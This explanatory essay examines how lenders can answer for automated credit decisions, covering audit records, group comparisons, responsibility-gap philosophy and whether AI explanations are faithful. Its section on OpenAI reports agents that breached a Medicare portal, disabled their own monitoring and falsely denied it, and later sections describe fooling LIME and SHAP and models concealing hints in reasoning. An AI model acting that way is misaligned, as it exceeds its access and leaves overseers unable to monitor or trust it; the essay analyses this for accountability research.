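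Both refusals with a score of 560 would pass. If a stranger's default was on the applicant's file, the lender could prove that its model had correctly turned the wrong data into 560. The applicant would catch the mistake only if the lender opened commitment B for her. If the model took off 50 points for her postcode, the lender could prove that the model does the same to everyone who lives there. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy.

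A lender can also prove some facts about the rule, for instance that her score would have been the same if her recorded gender had been different. But somebody has to think of the right fact to check, and a model that passes this gender test can still disadvantage women through other inputs. Kim's reply, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues concede that the tools for goals like non-discrimination are less robust than those for procedural regularity.

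The method also has to be built into the system from the start, and the proofs can be slow to compute for some uses. A credit model is small by the standards of modern AI, so a willing lender could probably manage the computation.

### Records from purchase to complaint

The cryptographic proof covers a single step, from the applicant's data to her result. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems often start elsewhere, for example in the system's purpose or its designers' assumptions. They propose that organisations make the whole process "reviewable" by keeping suitable records at every stage.

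Cobbe and colleagues take the idea of examining a decision as a process from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing such a decision mostly asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and avoided any appearance of bias, rather than whether the decision was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, although withholding them is sometimes unlawful. Cobbe and colleagues want to copy this approach without imposing the same legal standards on private companies.

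Their framework has four stages. For the loan, the records might look like this:

| Stage | Steps | Records the lender might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Board minutes on why it wanted a model, the risk assessment, the vendor's contract and any right to audit the vendor |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the past loans came from, why someone chose postcode as an input, the model's weights, the test results |
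| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The version of the model, the applicant's data and score, what any loan officer saw and did, the refusal letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who audited the system and why, what they found, what the lender changed, what it disclosed and to whom |

A reviewer can learn a lot from these records without understanding the model. In the postcode case, they would ask who chose postcode as an input and why. If nobody had recorded a reason, that would itself be a finding. The head of credit who confirmed the refusal could have reviewed it more thoroughly with these records.

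However, a list of inputs wouldn't show that the postcode lowered her score by 50 points, so the reviewer would still need the weights or a rerun. Cobbe and colleagues say that weights and the output of explanation tools may be worth recording. They object to relying on explanations of the model alone, so reviewability is more compatible with such explanations than it first appears.

They also warn against recording everything. A lender that hands over millions of log entries can bury the important ones, deliberately or by accident, and detailed records about people threaten their privacy. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and clear to their readers. They should also show what staff actually did. For example, a log may show that loan officers confirm each score in four seconds, even though the manual describes them reading every file.

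Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) develops a closely related idea. It defines traceability as establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The lender would have to be able to trace a refusal to a version of the model, and from there to the training data and the people who approved that version. Other researchers extend the trail across companies, an approach called decision provenance, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises. For the mistaken default, the trail would lead from the lender's file to the credit agency.

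Even a complete trail shows only what happened. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a study of software development by AI agents, finds that the usual tracing tools don't establish whether an action was justified. The lender might trace the use of postcodes to an engineer's request in March and a manager's approval in April, and still be unable to justify using them.

### Comparing groups of applicants

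An applicant can't tell from the explanation of her own refusal whether the lender treats other people better. Finding out takes a comparison of outcomes like the one Krishnan proposed, and the need for that comparison is one of the better arguments for audits over individual explanations.

Suppose an auditor takes 2,000 applications to a lender, half of them from each of two ethnic groups, and compares people with similar finances:

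| | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger finances | 480 of 600 (80%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Weaker finances | 160 of 400 (40%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| All applicants | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Group B's overall approval rate is 72% of group A's. In employment cases, US regulators have long treated anything under 80% as a warning sign. Part of the gap arises because more applicants in group B have weak finances. If the lender had approved group B applicants at the same rates as group A applicants with similar finances, it would have approved 560 people in group B instead of 460. So finances account for 8 of the 18 percentage points between the groups, and the other 10 need a different explanation. With this many applicants, a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, but with a tenth as many it could be.

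The auditor has to choose what counts as similar finances, and also what counts as fair. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true, and in practice no model could have satisfied both ideas of fairness. Cobbe and colleagues therefore want organisations to record which definition they chose. An organisation that chooses after seeing the results can usually find a definition that makes its system look fair. A lender could avoid suspicion of doing this by publicly committing to a definition beforehand.

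An audit of results can also find a gap without finding the cause. Kroll and colleagues describe testing a system only from the outside as the least powerful method available. They cite an experiment in which researchers showed that changing a user's gender changed the adverts the user saw, including adverts for well-paid jobs, but couldn't determine why. To close the 10-point gap, the lender would have to examine how the model uses postcodes and discover that they were responsible.

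Group figures are even less help to one person. Suppose the refused applicant belongs to group B. The lender refused 540 people in her group, and would have refused 440 at group A's rates. If the unexplained gap never worked in anyone's favour, 100 of the 540 lost a loan because of it, or fewer than one in five. She can't learn from the audit whether she is one of the 100. It gives her good reason to ask for a second look, and gives a regulator good reason to make the lender change the model, though that mostly helps later applicants.

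### Assurance cases

A lender with all these records and test results still has to turn them into a defence of its conduct. ICO's *Annexe 5*, part of the UK guide on explaining AI decisions, recommends a method that engineers developed for safety-critical systems. An assurance case sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a particular quality. A small part of one for the credit model might read:

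- **Goal:** the model treats applicants fairly.
- **Claim:** it doesn't disadvantage people because of their ethnicity.
- **Argument:** applicants with similar finances have similar approval rates, and the developers removed inputs that stood in for ethnicity.
- **Evidence:** the audit results, the list of removed inputs, and the minutes of the meeting that approved the list.

The lender in the table above couldn't honestly make that argument. It would have to fix the model or give up the claim. The main merit of the method is that it requires the lender to commit to a claim specific enough to be wrong.

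The lender can give the applicant a plain-language summary of the assurance case and give auditors the full version. A vendor can prepare an assurance case for its model, and the lender can pass on the relevant parts. But the ICO offers assurance cases as a way to organise explanations of the process, so they don't replace the reasons for a particular refusal. The Alan Turing Institute has since published a template for assurance cases that aim to show a system is explainable, so assurance cases and model explanations can be combined.

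The people who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A lender that receives its vendor's finished assurance case after deciding to buy the model has little reason to look for errors in it.

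### Who inspects the evidence

The applicant will rarely see most of this evidence. The ICO suggests keeping commercially sensitive or private material in a store that only overseers, assessors and auditors can open. That is reasonable, but she then depends on others to examine the evidence.

In most organisations, the people who examine the records are insiders. *Accountability Capture* reports a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, 87% of whom said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. 82% said someone in-house was responsible for making sure people followed the record-keeping rules. The most common reason for keeping records, mentioned by 74%, was to monitor or improve performance. Only 11% said an outside body had ever queried or challenged their records.

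The survey also has some evidence that people tamper with records. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who made mass changes to information so that it met their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The researchers recruited respondents online, most had no more than five years' experience, and one anecdote doesn't show how common the practice is. But a published commitment would expose this kind of tampering, because the altered records would no longer match it.

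New York City has tried to address the problem of insiders by law. Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. But employers still choose and pay their auditors. The law also doesn't require any particular audit result, so an employer with figures like those in the table could publish them and keep using the tool.

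In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, while the city department in charge had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer could therefore avoid scrutiny by ignoring the law completely. The city has a similar problem with its own systems, because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*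 (2026).

Audits may still work where a regulator takes them seriously, and the city has promised to improve. Financial regulators also know which lenders they supervise, whereas the New York department had to work out which employers were using AI. But New York's experience is a reason not to assume that a required audit will be carried out. How much the lender's evidence can be trusted depends on how likely it is that someone independent will examine it.

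### Logs for AI agents

Records become harder to keep when an AI agent makes the decision, because the agent may consult different sources and take different steps for each applicant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build agents that log their inputs, the tools they use, their outputs and their reasoning, including plans they rejected, and that the organisations that deploy them protect the logs from tampering. When several agents work together, it proposes that whoever coordinates them keep the logs consistent.

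The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations to keep the logs for at least six months. Under the amended timetable, this duty starts for credit scoring in December 2027. Six months is short for a dispute like CK's, which lasted more than five years, but banks will often keep logs for longer because they must treat them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that logs don't fulfil the Act's separate duty of human oversight.

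It also matters who can edit the log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of agents that trade in financial markets, treats any record that the agent can rewrite afterwards as only self-report, however detailed it is. It compares these agents with US broker-dealers, which must either store electronic records where nobody can overwrite them or keep a trail that can recreate the originals. Those rules don't settle whether a firm has to keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents and reasoning.

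US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, so their logs have to be good enough to reconstruct those reasons in a form that a consumer can read. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a working system in regulated finance where none of the agent frameworks produced such a record by itself. The engineers had to capture the messages passed between agents to find out which retrieved documents had contributed which factors to the outcome. An American lender with complete, tamper-proof and independently audited logs would still break the law if it couldn't tell an applicant that her postcode was a main reason for the refusal.

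## Whether anyone can fairly answer for a decision they could not foresee

Complete logs of a loan refusal might show that everyone involved did their job properly. Even if the vendor tested its model and the lender checked the tests, the model could still mark down a good customer for a reason nobody had thought to look for. Some philosophers think it would then be unjust to hold anyone responsible. If they are right, accountability that rests on people has a problem that better records can't solve.

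### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people usually divide responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, so someone who follows it controls the machine and is responsible for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For example, the owner is responsible if a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

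Machines that learn upset this division, because their behaviour depends partly on what they have picked up since they left the factory. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers didn't write and can't fully check, and that its users can't predict.
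3. So for some of the harm these machines cause, neither the makers nor the users had enough knowledge or control.
4. The machine can't take their place, because it can't bear responsibility.
5. So for some harms, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias takes the fourth step for granted and concentrates on the second. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings, and that anything that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias accepts this reply. He also thinks society can't do without such machines, so the gap will keep growing.

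He adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. This matters more than he allows, because the manufacturer would then be answering for its decision to sell the lifts rather than for the half-hour wait, which nobody foresaw. In the loan case, the lender made similar decisions when it bought the model and chose the pass mark.

In another footnote, Matthias says he thinks statistical knowledge is no help in deciding who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts perform close to their best, that doesn't guarantee that this lift will. This seems wrong for decisions made in bulk. The lender with the 2% error rate can't say which applicants it will treat wrongly this year, but it knows that there will be about 200. A manager who goes ahead with that knowledge has made a choice about those people and can reasonably be required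 to defend it.

A typical credit model is also easier to control than the lift. If the vendor trains it on past loans and then leaves it unchanged until the next version, the vendor can test the same model that will score the applicants. Matthias says that running test cases is the only way to find out what a neural network has learned. Nobody foresaw the 50-point postcode deduction, but rerunning one application with a different address would have revealed it. Matthias's conclusion requires that people could not have known about the problem, and the lender's staff may simply not have checked.

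Some errors would still escape any reasonable test. A model with hundreds of inputs may give an absurd result for one rare combination of them, and the problem may go unnoticed until the first applicant with that combination appears. For errors like this, there is a strong argument that no one can fairly answer for what they could not foresee.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They distinguish four:

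- **Culpability gap:** a system causes harm and nobody deserves the blame, as with the rare combination of inputs.
- **Moral accountability gap:** people can't explain their own conduct to each other, because part of the reasoning took place in a system they can't follow. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. A loan officer who sees only a score is in the same position.
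- **Public accountability gap:** citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Decisions that officials used to make face to face now depend on programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. A private lender wouldn't cause this gap, but a council that used a similar model to allocate hardship payments could.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build or use a system don't see it as their job to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to do so. An engineer at the vendor might think that fairness is the lender's business.

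Only the culpability gap depends on harm that nobody could foresee. A lender could know exactly how its model treats postcodes and still employ people who can't explain a refusal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large organisations caused harm with no clear culprit long before machines could learn. Learning systems add another source of confusion, and new technology alone won't solve the problem.

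### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Daniel Tigard denies that technology has created a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit, so there is still no gap.

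This is a fair answer to someone who insists on finding a culprit. It is less useful to the applicant, who may accept that nobody deserves blame and still reasonably want to know what happened and how to get the loan. Tigard also suggests that some machines might suitably bear some kinds of responsibility, but Bryson's objection that a machine has nothing to lose applies to this suggestion.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny the gap, but more practically. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators and others who shaped the machine. They see the real problem as control, meaning whether people build machines with a morally acceptable level of risk. In the loan case, this would mean asking whether 200 wrong decisions a year are too many, which is probably more useful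 than looking for the person who caused one of them.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, leaves open whether gaps exist but doubts that they would matter. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle, can't predict what it will do, and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. Hardly anybody would think the vehicle's autonomy excused her. A gap can therefore arise only where everybody took proper care and nobody meant any harm. Königs concludes that gaps won't encourage carelessness, because careless people can still be blamed, sued for damages and punished.

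The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that somebody can tell careful people from careless ones. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem against a similar argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. But engineers have long experience of which precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas people are still arguing about which are reasonable for AI. It is unclear, for example, whether a lender is careless if it never reruns its model with altered addresses. Without an agreed standard, the lender can describe almost any error as unforeseeable.

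In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Marc Champagne makes a different objection to Königs. He thinks a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is mainly about the word "gap", and Königs could drop the word and keep his argument.

A more serious limitation is that Königs's engineer designs, builds and operates the vehicle by herself. He sets the example up this way to exclude cases where many people contribute to a harm, and a credit model that a lender buys from a vendor is always such a case.

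### Answering without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener separates the duty to answer from blame. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him, people would rightly find him callous. Though blameless, he owes the parents an account of his part in the accident and of the care he took.

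Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability". It is less demanding than strict liability, because a driver who shows that he took proper care has answered for the harm and may owe nothing further.

The lender meets both of Kiener's conditions, because its decisions contributed to the refusal and it has a duty to guard against unfair refusals. It therefore has to answer for the refusal even if it took every reasonable precaution. This is the most useful of the replies to Matthias for the applicant, because she can question somebody without first proving that they should have known better.

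The answer may not tell the loan applicant much, though. Kiener says that answerability isn't the same as explainability, and that a driver who is known to be blameless can just say that he did his best and failed for reasons beyond his control. If a lender said this, the applicant would have to trust that it had been careful, because she can't judge whether it did its best until she learns what it did. An apology also won't help her if she applies for another loan next month.

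Kiener's view also creates a new problem, because if everyone who contributed to a harm must answer for it, then engineers, testers, executives and even regulators may all have to answer for the same refusal. Nobody has time to question them all, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. He suggests that someone could volunteer to take responsibility publicly. Volunteers give others permission to question them, so they can't complain that it was unfair to single them out. Nyholm and Lang similarly propose that the people involved with opaque healthcare systems voluntarily take on some responsibility for things that aren't strictly their fault.

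People may be unwilling to volunteer to take responsibility when a large claim is coming, and a vendor has little reason to do so. A lender can address this by assigning responsibility for the model's mistakes to a senior post before anything goes wrong. The head of credit then knows, on accepting the job, that they will have to answer for those mistakes, including ones they couldn't have predicted. They also need real power over the model, because otherwise they would only be a scapegoat.

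The head of credit can't take on blame in this way, because nobody becomes guilty by offering to be. If an error really was unforeseeable, the lender can fairly make them explain it to the applicant and the regulator, but it shouldn't fire them.

### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He thinks many moral choices are tragic because two obligations conflict and giving up either one leaves a moral stain. He imagines a doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. People cope with such a choice by persuading themselves it wasn't tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing it to another person just moves the burden, while passing it to a machine might remove some of it, but only if nobody then insists on holding a human responsible for the result.

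Danaher says this is only sometimes a good thing. A loan refusal is a poor candidate because the lender is mostly protecting its money, not torn between two duties. The benefit he describes also goes to the person who would otherwise have had to decide, while the person affected by the decision gains nothing and has fewer people to complain to. Even in the hospital, somebody would have to choose the machine's rule, and patients' families could still ask why that rule was chosen.

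### What the gap threatens

Matthias says in a note that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the gap look wider than it is. Königs separates blame from the duty to compensate and from punishment, and Kiener separates the duty to answer from all of them. The applicant could ask for several different things after an error that nobody could have foreseen:

| What she asks for | What it depends on | Does she have a fair claim to it? |
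|---|---|---|
| That somebody takes the blame | Somebody acted wrongly and knew, or should have known, better | Usually not |
| An account of the decision | The lender used the system on her and had a duty to guard against unfair refusals | Yes, though the lender may have little to say about the model |
| Compensation | The legal rule that applies | Not under a rule that requires fault, but possibly under a stricter one |
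| A new decision | Somebody has the power to make one | Yes |

When nobody could have foreseen a decision, the main difficulty is justifying blame and punishment. Accountability in Bovens's sense is still possible, because an actor can explain its conduct, face a judgement and put things right without having been at fault. For example, a forum that finds a lender was not at fault can still tell it to reverse a loan refusal.

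But an error that nobody could foresee may also be impossible to explain afterwards. The lender must then still account for the error, but will do so poorly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the moral accountability gap, and it remains even if the head of credit is willing to answer for the error.

### Many hands

Some errors go unforeseen because the knowledge needed to foresee them is split among several people. These are probably more common than errors that nobody could have foreseen even by pooling what they knew. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account after something goes wrong, and that more complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

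Helen Nissenbaum, who compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, put many hands first among four barriers to accountability in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. All four barriers could appear in the loan case:

- **Many hands:** several companies shape the score, and none of them makes the whole decision.
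- **Bugs:** people who see software errors as inevitable tend to see them as nobody's fault. An error rate of 2% can serve as the same excuse.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** the lender's staff tell the applicant that the system refused her.
- **Ownership without liability:** the vendor claims the model as its valuable property, while its contract limits what it will pay if the model goes wrong.

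Nissenbaum's remedies included a clearer standard of care for people who make software. Königs's argument also depends on such a standard. Nissenbaum also wanted to keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate.

In 1996 the many hands behind a system often worked for the same company. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), describe systems that depend on a chain of separate companies that pass data between them. Each company can see its immediate suppliers and customers but often little beyond them, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The lender, for example, knows its vendor but may never have heard of the company that trained the model.

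### The loan case along the chain

Suppose the vendor licenses its model from a separate developer, and a credit agency acts as the data broker that supplies the applicant's records. Under UK law, the position would probably be something like this:

| Company | Controller of what? | What it could have known | Could it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | The refusal | Approval rates by area, and the effect of a different address if its contract allowed reruns | Yes, and it is the easiest for her to find |
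| Vendor | Probably nothing in her case, if it only scores her on the lender's instructions | The test results, and patterns across all the lenders it supplies | Perhaps, though its contract may cap what the lender can recover from it |
| Developer | Any personal data it used for training | Which inputs the model uses and how much they count, but not the lender's pass mark | Uncertain, as it may be small or abroad |
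| Credit agency | The file it keeps on her | That the default belongs to somebody else, but not that it costs her 70 points | Probably |

No company in the table knows everything that went into the refusal. The credit agency could have discovered the mistaken default, and the developer could have discovered the postcode deduction, but only the lender knew that 600 was the pass mark. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This chain of companies is a good reason to distinguish knowledge from control, because the developer knows most about the model while the lender has most control over the decision.

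Each company can also avoid blame by pointing to the other's part in the decision. Suppose the two problems from the earlier example occur together. The applicant would have scored 640, but the model takes off 70 points for the stranger's default and 50 for her postcode, which leaves her with 520. She would have scored 590 without the default and 570 without the postcode deduction, and the lender would have refused her at either score. The credit agency and the developer can therefore each truthfully say that fixing their own problem would not have changed the outcome. She would have passed only if both deductions had been removed.

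Kiener discusses cases like this, in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce the outcome. He argues that one party's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. The agency and the developer must each answer in full, and neither can use the other as an excuse.

UK data protection law treats compensation similarly. If several companies are involved in the same processing of an applicant's data and share responsibility for the damage, she can claim full compensation from any one of them, and that company can then recover the others' shares. If she loses £500 and the credit agency was 80% responsible, she can collect the full £500 from the lender, which can then claim £400 from the agency. If the agency has gone bankrupt, the lender bears that £400 loss instead of the applicant. The right to recover the others' shares also addresses Kiener's worry about singling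 someone out. These rules may not cover a developer that never handled her data.

Explanations are harder than money to divide among several organisations. A lender that owes £500 can pay from its own funds and settle with the others later, but it can't give the developer's part of an explanation until the developer provides it, and it may have no contract with the developer. The lender can fairly answer for the missing part because it chose the supplier, as it can for a vendor's trade secrets.

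### Two incidents at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI had to answer for AI agents that did things it hadn't asked for. In June one of its agents breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

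Deciding who should answer for the breach didn't require settling whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. The company was the actor and the Australian government was the forum, much as the UK regulator's statements about agents would suggest. But the government couldn't question OpenAI for about three months because it hadn't heard about the breach. That delay is easier to judge than the breach itself. Either OpenAI knew sooner and people there decided not to tell the government, or it was running an agent without keeping track of what the agent did. Matthias's argument might excuse the breach, but it doesn't excuse either withholding the news or failing to monitor the agent.

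On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

This is close to a pure example of people answering for a system they can't explain. The admission was honest, and more useful than a confident guess would have been. OpenAI could still answer for what its people had done, such as how much access they gave the agents and what they changed afterwards. However, it was speaking to the general public, which Bovens doesn't count as a forum, so the statement becomes part of an accountability relationship only if a regulator or court takes it up.

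The defence that nobody could have known also gets weaker with each incident. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). After that many, a company may not be able to predict what the next agent will do, but it can predict that some agent will misbehave, and it has to decide how much access to give agents with that in mind. It also can't count on agents to report their own misbehaviour, since one of the agents in the October cases falsely denied having weakened the monitoring.

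## Whether explanations produced by AI systems are true

An AI system's explanation can be clear but wrong. This problem is common, and the OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening the company's monitoring is an extreme case. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her loan because of her card debt, when the real reason was her postcode. She may pay off the card, apply again and be refused again, which would leave her worse off than if the lender had told her nothing.

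A lender can take most kinds of explanation from its own decisions and records, as the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute point out, so doubts about whether an AI system's explanations are true mainly concern the rationale. A rationale is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) divide faithfulness into parts in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The stated reasons must have made a difference, the output must depend on them and not on something else, and the explanation must not leave out an important cause, though it doesn't have to describe every internal step. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

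### How attribution tools work

LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for explaining the output of a scoring model. Neither looks inside the model. For the refused applicant, LIME would work roughly like this:

1. It makes many copies of her application, each with random changes to facts such as her income and debts.
2. It runs the credit model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like her real application.
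4. It fits a simple formula to the results, with one number for each fact.
5. It reports the facts with the largest numbers as the ones that mattered most.

The tool looks for the simple formula g that minimises Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g). Here f is the credit model, x′ is a copy, π(x′) is its weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the formula's complexity.

SHAP sets these weights using a rule from game theory for dividing a shared result among the players. It starts from the score of a typical applicant and adds the refused applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order. Each fact's weight is its average effect on the score, and the weights add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores.

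Suppose a typical applicant scores 620 and the model takes off 60 points from anyone who has both high card debt and a new job. The refused applicant has both, so she scores 560. Whichever fact SHAP adds second appears to lower the score by 60 points and the first appears to have no effect, so on average each gets 30. Paying off the card would bring her to 620 and get her the loan, but she might conclude from the SHAP values that it would bring her only to 590, below the pass mark of 600. SHAP divided the 60 points correctly, but its values don't show how her score would change if she paid off the card.

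### Hiding a discriminatory rule

A dishonest lender could also control what these tools report. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies often look unlike real applications. A random change might produce a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. They trained a second model to tell the copies from real applications, then built a system that applied a discriminatory rule to the real applications and a harmless rule to the copies. Because the tools learn mostly from the copies, they mostly report the harmless rule.

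One of their tests used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The hidden rule decided by gender alone, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate first for 91% of the applicants held back for testing, and for 85% of them SHAP no longer ranked gender first. The version built to fool LIME still made every real decision by gender, while the version built to fool SHAP followed the gender rule for 80% of applicants.

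This result was serious for regulators who hoped to detect discrimination with attribution tools. But somebody has to build the deception on purpose, and it hides the rule only from tools that depend on artificial data. An auditor who compared approvals for real men and women would immediately see that the lender approved only one gender. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt to make the tools resist the attack.

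### Tools that disagree

An honest lender is more likely to find that two tools give different explanations of the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several tools on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a tool list a bankruptcy as a factor in favour of refusing a loan, while another listed it as a factor against refusing.

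One measure of agreement between two explanation tools is the share of top reasons that both list. If one tool lists card debt, postcode and income, and another lists card debt, job and a default, they agree on one reason in three. In tests on four datasets, six common tools often disagreed.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite tool, or didn't know what to do. The samples were small, but the finding is a problem for anyone who wants accountability to depend on these tools, because a lender that can choose between three explanations can send the applicant the one that makes the lender look best.

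*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more often. That would reduce some confusion among data scientists, but two tools can agree and both be wrong. For an ordinary credit model, the lender has better options. It can use a model that people can read, as Rudin recommends, or rerun the application with one fact changed and see what happens to the score.

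### Planting a hint

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers often ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, so they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

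Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint about the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably better. The kind of hint made a big difference:

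| What the hint claimed | Share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody had obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

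These rates also depend on how researchers run the test, so a model's honesty can't be given as a single number. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test, and Young suggests that more explicit hints partly explain the difference. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

In a rougher count by keyword, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though the answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include reasons. A refused loan applicant normally sees the refusal letter but not the reasoning behind it. A lender that used a language model would need to keep the reasoning and compare it with the letter.

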